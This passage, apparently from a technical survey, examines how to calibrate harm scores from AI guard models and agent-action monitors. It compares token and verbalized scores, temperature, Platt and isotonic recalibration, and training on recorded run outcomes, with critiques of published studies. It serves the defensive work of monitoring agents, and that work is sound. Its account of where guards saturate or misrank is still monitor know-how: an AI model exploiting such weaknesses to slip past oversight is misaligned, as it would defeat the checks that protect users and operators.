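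A token score requires only one pass through the model and no generated text, and can in principle take any value between 0 and 1. But it requires access to logits or token probabilities, which some providers do not expose. Liu and colleagues note that their corrections don't work on closed guards for this reason. Some other commercial models do provide this access. *I-CALM* (2026), for example, uses token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned for GPT-4o mini.

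The main weakness of token scores is that they saturate near 0 and 1, most severely in guards that write out their reasoning first. In the reasoning guard described earlier, 99.8% of scores were at one end or the other. Running such a guard several times and counting its verdicts would add little. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Dongbin Na had the guard rewrite its reasoning five times for the same input, and two versions led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Some saturation may be only rounding, because log-odds of 20 and 30 both convert to a probability of exactly 1 in a standard 32-bit number. A developer can avoid that loss by storing logits instead of probabilities.

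### Asking the model to write a number

To get a verbalized estimate, the developer asks the model for a probability and extracts the number from its reply. The question has to define the harm so that the developer can later check whether it happened. "How likely is this command to destroy data that someone needs?" meets this requirement, but "How risky is this command?" does not.

Extracting the number also takes some care. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, uses a program that first looks for a number near a word such as "confidence" and otherwise takes the last standalone number. The program converts percentages and ratings out of 10 or 100 to the range from 0 to 1, and assigns 0.5 if it finds no number. It then subtracts the confidence from 1 to get a risk.

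Two of these steps would cause problems for a harm score. Subtracting success confidence from 1 gives the probability of failure, not of damage. A default of 0.5 would put every unreadable reply far above a blocking threshold of 1/11, so a formatting error would be treated as a dangerous action. Recording the scores for unreadable replies as missing would be better.

Verbalized estimates work with any model that returns text, but they tend to cluster on round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both now old, for the probability that an email was phishing. Across all the emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. Neither gave a value between 0.3 and 0.7, and their smallest values above zero were 0.05 and 0.1. A small classifier fine-tuned on the same task produced 1,176 different values.

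Averaging repeated answers gives finer scores. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random, a single run gave 33 different values and the average of three runs gave 105. At a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails, averaging raised the share of bad emails caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false alarms stayed at about 0.5%. Part of that gain only reversed a loss caused by the randomness, since GPT-4o's ordinary answers caught 56.4% at their own threshold. Averaging requires three runs per email instead of one.

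Where token probabilities are available, a developer can combine the two methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model has begun to write its confidence and has reached "0.", so that the next token must be a digit. Instead of taking the digit the model chooses, one averages over all ten, weighted by their probabilities $P(d)$:

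$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the model gives the digit 0 a probability of 70%, 1 a probability of 20% and 2 a probability of 10%, the score is 0.09. The score varies smoothly but cannot fall below 0.05, so for rare harms it would need a correction or a second digit.

### Token and verbalized scores compared

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and verbalized estimates are not interchangeable, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Most direct comparisons use questions with known answers, so they measure a model's confidence that it is correct rather than its estimates of harm. Early comparisons had conflicting results. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, report that Tian and colleagues found stated probabilities better calibrated in 2023, while Ni and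 colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions. Xiong and colleagues, in work first released in 2023, got better results from agreement between repeated answers than from stated confidence.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure token probability. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. In one measurement that text was the bare question, and in another it was the prompt that had produced the answer.

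In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) compared the scores on nine open reasoning models and five mathematics and question-answering tasks. They averaged token probabilities over either the whole response, including the reasoning, or the final answer alone.

| Study | Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang | Verbalized | 0.433 | 0.702 |
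| | Token, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| | Token, in the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Zollo and colleagues | Verbalized | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| | Token, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| | Token, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |

In Kim and Kang's study, the two token readings have almost the same ECE but err in opposite directions. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question, usually too low, and 0.732 in the original prompt, always too high. Changing the context reversed which kind of score was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and improved the ranking of answers by token score in all 20. Most of the effect came from the instruction in the prompt. A developer should therefore read a guard's score in the exact prompt used in deployment and recheck the correction whenever that prompt changes.

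The results from Zollo and colleagues suggest that guards that reason before their verdict may be poorly calibrated. Such a guard's verdict word corresponds to the final answer in their study, which was the worst calibrated of the three scores. But the results may not carry over to a guard that chooses between two fixed words. The same answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them.

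*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) is closer to harm scoring, because it compares token scores with verbalized scores on safety classification as well as on detecting false statements. Token scores did better when false alarms had to be rare. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless cases, verbalized scores caught no harmful cases on several datasets. Coarse scores could explain this, because if more than 1% of harmless cases share the highest stated value, any threshold low enough to flag a case also flags too many harmless ones.

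This comparison matters more than the differences in ECE for an agent whose actions are mostly harmless, because a fitted curve can often correct poor calibration but not poor ranking. It favours token scores wherever they are available, although the evidence comes from text classification, not from actions with recorded outcomes.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number $T$:

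$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A score of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89. Dividing that by a temperature of 2.5 gives 1.56, which converts back to a score of about 0.83. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 at any temperature. Temperatures above 1 move other scores toward 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them toward 0 or 1.

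Pulling scores toward the middle also raises the low ones. At a temperature of 2.5, the score for the table deletion rises from 2% to 17%, and a policy that blocks actions scoring above 1/11 now blocks every action whose original score was more than about 0.3%. This correction is right if the guard was overconfident in its "safe" verdicts. Otherwise, it makes the policy block actions it should allow.

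To find $T$, the developer computes the log loss for many values of $T$ on labelled cases that the model did not train on, and keeps the value with the lowest loss. Other proper scores would also work. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which applies the method to models that grade steps of reasoning as good or bad, suggests the Brier score. The developer then fixes $T$ and measures the result on a third set of cases.

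Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Both $a$ and $b$ are usually fitted by logistic regression, with the old log-odds as the only input and the outcome as the target. Some descriptions, such as the one in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), put the probability into the formula instead of its log-odds. That version is a poor choice for rare harms, because 0.1% and 1% are so close on the probability scale that they would come out nearly equal.

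The intercept matters most for a model made cautious by extra weight on harmful cases in training, because a weight of $w$ adds $\ln w$ to the log-odds of every score. The table shows scores after training with a weight of 10. It also shows them after two separate corrections, one using the temperature that gives exactly the right score for an action with a true risk of 2%, and the other using an intercept of −2.3.

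| True risk | Score after tenfold weight | Temperature 0.41 | Intercept −2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| 9.1% | 50% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.6% | 50% |

The temperature that corrects the estimate for the 2% action puts the estimate for the 0.5% action at a seventh of its true risk. No temperature changes the 50% estimate for the action with a true risk of 9%. A single intercept corrects all four estimates.

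The intercept also makes the average score match the data. At the best fit, the sum of $p'_i - y_i$ over the fitting cases is zero, so the average corrected score equals the share of those cases that ended in harm. Temperature scaling gives no such guarantee. But this also means that the intercept absorbs the base rate of the fitting data, so fitting it on balanced data inflates the scores just as balanced training does. When only the base rate differs, so that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before, the developer can correct for this by adding

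$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

to the log-odds, where $\pi$ is the base rate in each setting.

The number of harmful cases limits how precisely anyone can estimate the intercept. With ten harmful cases among thousands of harmless ones, a 95% interval for the corrected odds runs from about half the estimate to about double it, and collecting more harmless cases barely narrows it.

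### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression does not assume any particular shape for the curve. It looks for the function $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - g(p_i)\right)^2$$

on the condition that $g$ never decreases as the old score rises. The standard procedure has the awkward name of "pool adjacent violators". One sorts the cases by score, computes the share of harm at each score, and looks for places where a higher score has a lower share. Wherever this happens, one merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their combined share, and one repeats this until the shares never fall.

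Suppose an agent's written estimates take four values, with these results:

| Stated probability | Actions | Harmful | Observed share | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10% |

Actions scored 10% caused harm less often than actions scored 5%, so the procedure merges the two groups, which together had 5 harmful actions out of 300. The new scores are much closer to the observed frequencies, but the developer can no longer distinguish actions originally scored 5% from those scored 10%.

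Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes it as more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling. The example shows why, since the order of the middle groups depended on five harmful actions. If the lowest group happens to contain no harmful actions, isotonic regression gives it a score of exactly zero, and the first harm that later occurs in that group makes the log loss infinite.

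Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two scores, but isotonic regression can change the AUROC because it creates ties. Ties usually lower the AUROC slightly on new data, though they can raise it slightly if the tied cases were in the wrong order. When Zollo and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the token scores in their study, the ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069 and the AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647. Isotonic regression also gave a lower ECE on these scores than Platt scaling, temperature scaling or sorting the scores into ten bins.

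They fitted the curve without correctness labels, by checking whether a second answer to the same question agreed with the first. This works for quiz questions because models tend to repeat correct answers more often than wrong ones. It would be much riskier for harm estimates, because a guard that has not seen where the backups are stored may label the deletion safe every time, and the method would then count that wrong answer as correct.

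### Recalibrating round numbers

Temperature and Platt scaling can't be applied directly when a model writes exactly 0 or 1, because the log-odds of those numbers are infinite. The developer has to replace them with slightly less extreme numbers, and this arbitrary choice affects the result. If 0 becomes 0.1%, a temperature of 2.5 turns it into 6%. If 0 becomes one in a million, the same temperature gives 0.4%. With a blocking threshold of 1%, the system would block every action the agent rated 0 in the first case and allow them all in the second.

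Isotonic regression avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. For a model that mostly gives the same dozen numbers, it amounts to a lookup table that replaces each number with the share of cases where harm followed. In the example above, a stated 0% becomes 0.2%.

Experiments on success confidence suggest that such a table can correct most of the calibration error in stated numbers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27, which isotonic regression reduced to between 0.005 and 0.032. The same models' token-based confidence had an ECE between 0.03 and 0.11 after temperature scaling. After correction, stated confidence therefore matched observed accuracy at least as well as token-based confidence did, although it had been much worse before.

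The phishing experiment seems to contradict this, because recalibration there had no effect on decisions. Bista and colleagues wanted to flag no more than 1% of legitimate emails. Using Claude's scores, they chose a threshold on one set of emails, but it flagged 4% of the legitimate emails in the test set. The rate was exactly the same after temperature scaling or isotonic regression. They explain that recalibrating the 11 distinct scores still leaves 11 distinct scores, so the threshold falls between the same two as before.

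This result depends on how they set the threshold. After each correction, they chose a new threshold to meet a limit on false alarms. This method depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it gains nothing from better probabilities. But if a developer blocks actions above a fixed threshold of 1/11 (about 9.1%), lowering a stated 10% to 1.7% changes a block to an approval.

Bista and colleagues met their limit in another way, by comparing each new email with 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. If $s$ is the new email's score and $s_i$ are the scores of the $n$ legitimate ones, they compute

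$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

and flag the email when the result is at most 1%. If future legitimate emails resemble the earlier ones, this flags no more than 1% of them on average. For Claude it reduced false alarms from 4% to 0.8%, and the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The number is useful for limiting needless blocks, but it is not a probability of harm. It says how unusual a score would be for a harmless email, whatever the share of harmful ones. The test also counted ordinary spam as positive, and spam made up 71% of the positive emails, so a model that rightly gave spam a low phishing probability would have seemed to miss it.

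### Temperature scaling on guard models

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran the best-known test on guard models. Most of their datasets had no separate validation cases, so they fitted one temperature for each guard on XSTest, a small set of prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution, and applied it to all the other datasets. The expected calibration error (ECE) they report is for each guard's confidence in its verdict.

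The gains on user prompts nearly disappear when XSTest is excluded. With XSTest included, the first Llama Guard's average error fell from 28.5% to 26.3%. Its error on XSTest itself fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, while the published figures for the other six prompt datasets average 29.8% before and 29.1% after. Of the six guards that judge prompts, three improved on those six datasets, by at most 0.7 percentage points, and three became worse, by up to one point.

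Temperature scaling did somewhat better on model responses, lowering ECE for eight of nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The ninth, MD-Judge, had been the best calibrated before scaling, and its ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

One reason for the small gains is that temperature scaling never changes a verdict. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1%, which could only happen if it labelled most of them safe with high confidence. Temperature scaling lowered that confidence and reduced the ECE to 66.7%. To reduce it further, a correction would have had to move many scores across the 50% threshold, which requires an intercept.

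Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which sets an intercept without labels. They gave each guard a blank input, measured its bias toward one verdict, and removed that bias from all its scores. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by about 200. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on an OpenAI moderation dataset, where it was already poorly calibrated. Such a large shift helps when nearly every case is harmful but hurts when many are harmless. Because an agent's actions are mostly harmless, developers should be very wary of taking an intercept from a blank input.

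Later studies report better results for temperature scaling. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) finds that it reduced the ECE of two overconfident guards, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The same study also trained guards to give consistent scores when a text is reworded. Without temperature scaling, these guards were calibrated about as well as the temperature-scaled ones, or better. Irrelevant differences in wording had apparently caused part of the original error, which a curve fitted to the scores alone could not have identified.

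ResponseGuard, the label-only model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, had the largest relative gain on a guard. A single temperature reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The model compares a request, its response and any image to a few learned examples of safe and harmful content, then converts the difference in similarity into a probability. Its design limits the log-odds to between −10 and 10, so the scores do not all end up at the extremes.

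This result is encouraging, but Na does not report which cases he used to fit the temperature. If they were also the test cases, the 1.5% is somewhat too favourable, though fitting a single number leaves little room for overfitting. If they were other cases from the same benchmarks, the figure applies to texts of that kind, and temperature scaling does much worse in tests on unseen formats. His ECE also measures verdict confidence, so it doesn't show whether the harm scores are accurate.

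ResponseGuard's scores were also useful for deciding which cases to refer to someone else. When the guard referred the half of the cases in which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Temperature scaling did not contribute to this drop, because the guard would have referred the same half without it.

### Platt scaling on agent plans

*NEXUS* comes closest to scoring an agent about to act, because its logistic regression scores a plan of tool calls before any of them runs. The output looks like a harm score, but the training labels record whether a plan counts as unsafe by design, not whether it caused damage. The researchers trained the scorer on 240 synthetic plans, fitted the corrections on 60 more, and tested them on the remaining 128.

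| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

Platt scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of about 6.5. The researchers chose it over isotonic regression partly because, they say, it had the lowest ECE, but their own figures contradict this. Their other reason, that isotonic regression could overfit on 60 plans, is sound.

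Part of the improvement may come from the intercept in Platt scaling. About four in five of the synthetic plans are unsafe, and training gave both classes equal total weight, so each safe plan counted about four times as much as an unsafe one. By the derivation for weighted losses, this weighting lowers the log-odds of harm by about 1.4 for every plan, and the intercept can add that amount back.

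A test of this size can show that the uncorrected scores were probably wrong, but it is too small to show how accurate the corrected ones are. Even perfectly calibrated scores have some ECE in a small sample, because outcomes vary by chance. For 128 independent plans and a Brier score of 0.041, their expected ECE is roughly 0.014 or more, depending on how the uncertain cases are grouped. The uncorrected scores' ECE of 0.085 is well above that level. The ECEs after Platt scaling and isotonic regression are both about at that level, so the difference between them is not evidence that either method is better.

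The plans were also far from independent, because nine templates generated 420 of the 428. The test plans therefore closely resemble those used to fit the correction, and the effective sample is smaller than 128. The paper also describes a validation set of 63 plans, but the training, fitting and test plans already add up to 428, so some plans must have served two purposes.

The researchers also credit the calibrated score with better decisions. When a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the system blocks it if the score is at least 0.75 and asks the user otherwise. Using the score changed the decision from asking to blocking for 35 of the 128 test plans, and all 35 changes matched the labels. This result shows that the score ranks plans usefully, but it does not measure calibration. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the plans in the same order, so a suitable threshold on the uncorrected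 score would have produced the same 35 changes.

These probabilities would need a large base-rate correction before being used on ordinary traffic, because 103 of the 128 plans in the test set are unsafe. If 0.5% of real plans were unsafe and the plans otherwise looked the same, the odds of harm would be about 820 times lower at every score. A plan at the blocking threshold of 75% would then have a true risk of about 0.4%.

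## Experiments that train on runs with known outcomes

Suppose a model gives two table deletions the same 2% probability of harm, but one database has separate backups while the other keeps its backups on the same storage volume. Recalibration can't give these deletions different scores. To do that, the model has to learn which details of a run matter, and it can learn this from earlier runs if someone recorded which ones lost data.

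### From a finished run to a training example

The developer collects trajectories and records whether harm followed each one. They then choose a decision point, usually just before a tool call runs, and remove everything after it. The remaining instructions, earlier steps and proposed action become the input, and the recorded outcome becomes the target.

If training uses a proper scoring rule such as log loss, the best possible score for an input $x$ is

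$$q^*(x) = \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x)$$

which is the share of runs that ended in harm among all those that looked the same at that point. If 200 runs reached the deletion of an apparently unused table with no sign of separate backups, and 14 of them lost data, the best score is 7%.

Each example must leave out everything written after the action. If the input includes later text, such as an error message from a failed attempt to restore the table, the model will do very well in tests but be useless for predicting harm before the action runs. The developer must also keep all the examples cut from one run together, in either the training data or the test data, because a run with 50 tool calls yields 50 examples but only one outcome.

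A label for the whole run also measures the risk of the run rather than how much the next action adds to that risk. If an agent lists the tables in a database just before deleting the wrong one, the listing gets a high score, although blocking it might not prevent the deletion. To measure what an action adds, the developer would have to compare what happens with and without it.

### One outcome or sixteen continuations

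An ordinary log gives each decision point a single outcome, 0 or 1. If the developer can restore the exact state, they can restart the agent there $N$ times and use the fraction of continuations that end in harm. When the true risk is $C$, the standard error of this fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{N}}$$

If the true risk at a decision point is 50%, the fraction of 16 continuations that end in harm has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so it will usually be between 25% and 75%. For rare harms, the fraction is a poor estimate of the risk at any one decision point. If the true risk is 1%, all 16 continuations end safely 85% of the time, which gives a training target of zero. Otherwise, the target is at least 6.25%.

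Such errors largely cancel in training, because the average target over many similar points is still close to 1%. They do not cancel in testing, so even a perfect predictor would have a Brier score of about $C(1-C)/N$ when compared with these fractions.

Restarting from one state also leaves hidden facts unchanged. If the backups are on the same volume as the table, all 16 deletions destroy them; otherwise none do. For a single irreversible command, running 16 continuations may therefore provide no more information than running one.

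This matters when the developer can afford only $B$ runs. Suppose the risk varies with variance $\tau^2$ among states that look identical to the scorer, and outcomes from the same state vary by chance with average variance $\sigma^2$. With $N$ continuations per state, the estimate of the average risk has variance

$$\frac{N\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{B}$$

This grows with $N$, so the developer learns more from one outcome in each of many states, as long as new states are no harder to reach than new continuations are to run. Repeated continuations are worthwhile when states are hard to reach, or when the developer wants to check the score of a particular decision.

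### Sampled continuations for chat replies

Xinzhe Huang and colleagues (2026) used sampled continuations to train *ProbGuard*, a different system from the Markov-chain monitor of the same name described earlier. This guard scores chat replies rather than actions. It uses the first few tokens of a model's reply to estimate the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe.

Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B begin answering 3,000 harmful prompts. They stopped each answer after 5 to 15 tokens and sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens from that point. A separate judge model, CalibEval, assessed every continuation, and they used the average of its assessments as the target for training with log loss.

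The guard's input includes the tokens that the model might have written as well as those it did write. For each position, the researchers take the 50 most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities $\bar p_j$ to add up to one, and average the vectors $\mathbf{e}_j$ that represent them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar p_j\,\mathbf{e}_j$$

If a reply begins with "Sure" when "Sorry" was almost as likely, the input reflects both possibilities.

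The researchers compared the guard with 13 other methods on nine combinations of three models and three datasets, after ten tokens of each reply. These are the averages for five of the methods:

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| P(True) | 0.276 | 0.283 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.142 | 0.131 |
| ProbGuard | 0.029 | 0.037 |

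The Brier score was 79.6% lower than that of the best alternative, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, and the ECE was 71.9% lower. The Brier score was the lowest in all nine combinations, but for Llama 3 on the S-Eval dataset, a method called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE (0.094 compared with 0.099). The abstract's claim of the best calibration in all nine combinations is therefore true of the Brier score but not of the ECE.

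P(True) is a token score, taken from the probability the model gives to the word "True" when it assesses its own output. Verbalized confidence had a lower Brier score than P(True) in all nine combinations and a lower ECE in seven. This is some evidence against always preferring token scores, although the comparison does not include a measure of how well either method ranked the replies.

Most of the improvement seems to come from training on sampled outcomes. Huang and colleagues kept the same targets but gave the guard only the tokens the model actually wrote. The Brier score for Qwen3 on the PKU dataset was then 0.0159, compared with 0.0141 for the full version and 0.1151 for the streaming Qwen3Guard.

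But the comparison also favours the new guard. The researchers trained it with the same three datasets, three models and judge that they used to test it, while most of the other guards were trained to label text. The comparison leaves out the natural baseline, an existing guard recalibrated on the new targets, for example with Platt scaling.

The Brier scores are also lower than they would be in most other studies because the predictions are compared with fractions instead of single outcomes. The researchers compared the 16-sample fractions for Qwen3 on PKU with fractions from 128 samples and found a root-mean-square difference of 0.071. Squaring this gives about 0.005, so over a third of the guard's score of 0.0141 is sampling error in those 16-sample fractions. Based on the same figures, the guard's Brier score would probably be about 0.10 if each prediction were compared with a single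 outcome.

The guard is calibrated to its judge, which is not the same as being calibrated to harm. On a test set labelled by people, CalibEval flagged 94.4% of the unsafe replies and 5.8% of the safe ones. If these error rates held everywhere, a starting point with a true risk of $C$ would have an average target of

$$0.944\,C + 0.058\,(1-C) = 0.058 + 0.886\,C$$

so a true risk of 0.5% would become 6.2%. With rare harms, nearly all of the score would come from the judge's false alarms. The choice of judge matters even more. On the same test set GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of the safe replies, and a guard trained on its verdicts would have learned much higher risks.

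Training only on harmful prompts does not distort the scores the way balanced training does. Each target fraction describes only its own starting point, so adding dangerous starting points does not change the other targets. Selecting examples by how they ended would have distorted the scores. Still, the guard's scores for everyday requests are extrapolated from harmful ones.

Applying this method to agents would take far more resources. A chat model can restart from its tenth token just by generating more text. Restarting an agent means restoring its files, databases and outside services to the same state, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A developer would need copies of these systems that can be reset.

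### A Markov chain over symbolic states

The older *ProbGuard*, by Haoyu Wang and colleagues, monitors agents and learns from recorded runs without restarting them. An expert first writes a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each moment of a run becomes a symbolic state that records which conditions hold. The system counts how often each state follows each other state in the recorded runs. In one example, a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%.

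The risk in a state is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from it. Each state's risk is the average of the risks of the states that can follow it, weighted by how likely they are:

$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,h(s')$$

with $h = 1$ for unsafe states and $h = 0$ for states from which the agent can't reach one. Suppose an agent is in the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it stays there with probability 60%, turns the stove off and finishes with probability 30%, and leaves with probability 10%. When it is away, it stays away with probability 50%, returns with probability 30% and causes a fire with probability 20%. Solving the two equations gives a risk of 12% while the agent is in the kitchen and 47% once it has left. The monitor can therefore warn before anything has burned.

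The accuracy of these probabilities depends on which conditions the expert lists. A Markov chain's predictions depend only on its current state, so they are the same for an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago, unless the expert has added a condition for elapsed time. Wang and colleagues' example needs such a condition because its rule is that the agent must not leave the stove unattended for more than ten minutes. Each added condition can double the number of states, which leaves fewer recorded transitions per state.

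Rare harms may never appear in the records at all. To avoid treating them as impossible, the system adds a small constant $\alpha$ to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If $n_{ij}$ of the $n_i$ recorded transitions from state $i$ went to state $j$, and $k_i$ transitions are possible, the estimate is

$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + \alpha k_i}$$

If an unsafe transition never occurs in 184 observations of a state with four possible successors, its estimated probability is 0.5% with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.05% with $\alpha = 0.1$. The harm score then depends more on the designer's choice of $\alpha$ than on the data.

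Wang and colleagues also analyze how many recorded runs are needed to bound the error in the learned chain. The bound covers only the transitions between the chosen states, so it doesn't account for an important condition that the expert left out. Their main results measure how early the monitor gives warnings. For self-driving cars, it predicted traffic violations and collisions up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms. This is evidence that the scores rise before harm, but it doesn't test their calibration.

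### Predicting whether a finished run succeeded

A third approach summarizes each run as a set of numbers and fits a simple model to them. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimated the probability that an agent's final answer was correct. They computed 48 features from the probabilities of the tokens the agent generated. These features describe how confidence changed from step to step, how much it varied within each step, how confident the agent was at the start and end, and how long the run was. A logistic regression converts the features into the estimated probability. One version uses all 48 features, and another drops those that contribute little.

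The researchers tested the method on eight sets of tasks, with at most 500 runs in each. The table shows results for the reduced version on factual questions (SimpleQA) and on very difficult expert questions (HLE).

| Tasks | Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Verbalized | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | Trajectory features | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
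| HLE | Verbalized | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | Trajectory features | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA, the features improved the ranking and the Brier score, but the ECE was nearly the same as with temperature scaling. The much larger improvement on HLE probably means less, because the fitted model had mostly learned that success was rare. The published scores imply that the agent answered only about 10% of the HLE questions correctly, and always predicting 10% would give a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as the fitted model's. Temperature scaling couldn't correct for the low success rate, because it can't move a score from above 50% to below it.

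The HLE labels are also doubtful. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human experts 90% to 95% of the time on a sample of runs. If it marked 5% of the wrong answers as correct, nearly half of the recorded successes on HLE would be false.

Zhang and colleagues also took models fitted to one set of tasks and used them on other tasks without refitting. The table compares the reduced models with models fitted to the target tasks.

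| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if fitted on target | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

A model fitted to SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as one fitted to HotpotQA. It did much worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last row is the most informative for harm scores. A model fitted to MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one fitted to HLE, but its probabilities were wrong by about 50 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to different patterns of reasoning, since MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice. Because AUROC was unchanged, a simpler explanation may be that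 success was much more common on MMLU-Pro. If so, refitting only the intercept on a modest number of labelled HLE runs would remove most of the error.

The researchers then fitted a general model to seven sets of tasks and tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 multi-step assistant tasks. Its ECE was 0.118, which they call the best calibration, compared with 0.142 for a model fitted to GAIA. But its Brier score was worse, at 0.245 compared with 0.233, and so was its AUROC. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the success rate, so the general model scored barely better than an uninformative forecast.

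The method cannot yet score an action before the agent takes it, because it uses features of the whole run, including the last step. The researchers suggest applying the same features to unfinished runs. Using a simple model may carry over better to predicting harm. With 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, the logistic regression had lower average error than neural networks trained on the same data, and its results varied much less. Failed answers are common enough for a few hundred runs to be useful, but at a harm rate of 0.5%, 400 runs would contain only about two harmful ones.

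### Hand-set targets in a world model

*DreamGuard* learns from runs with a marked point of danger, but its designers chose part of what it learns to predict. Its central component, a world model, is a network that compresses the run so far into a fixed-size state and predicts the next state if the proposed action goes ahead. The researchers first trained the world model to predict what the agent would observe next. They then trained *DreamGuard*'s two risk scores, one for immediate hazard and one for accumulating risk, on the predicted state.

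The immediate-hazard score learns from labels on individual steps. A language model proposed the labels and two people reviewed them, using rules specific to each benchmark. For the accumulating risk, a step that comes $d$ steps before the first hazard, within a fixed horizon, gets the target

$$e^{-(d-1)/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ controls how quickly the target shrinks with distance. Steps outside the horizon and steps in safe runs get zero.

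The result is a harm probability discounted by distance. With $\rho = 3$, a 40% chance of a hazard four steps ahead gives a target of about 15% on average. A score of 15% could therefore mean a fairly likely hazard several steps ahead or an unlikely one at the next step.

At runtime *DreamGuard* combines the immediate score with two running averages of the accumulating score:

$$S = 1 - \prod_i (1 - w_i p_i)$$

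This formula would give the probability of at least one event if the $p_i$ were probabilities of independent events. But the two averages come from the same series of scores, so the formula counts some of the same evidence twice. With all the weights set to 1, three scores of 20% give a combined score of 49%.

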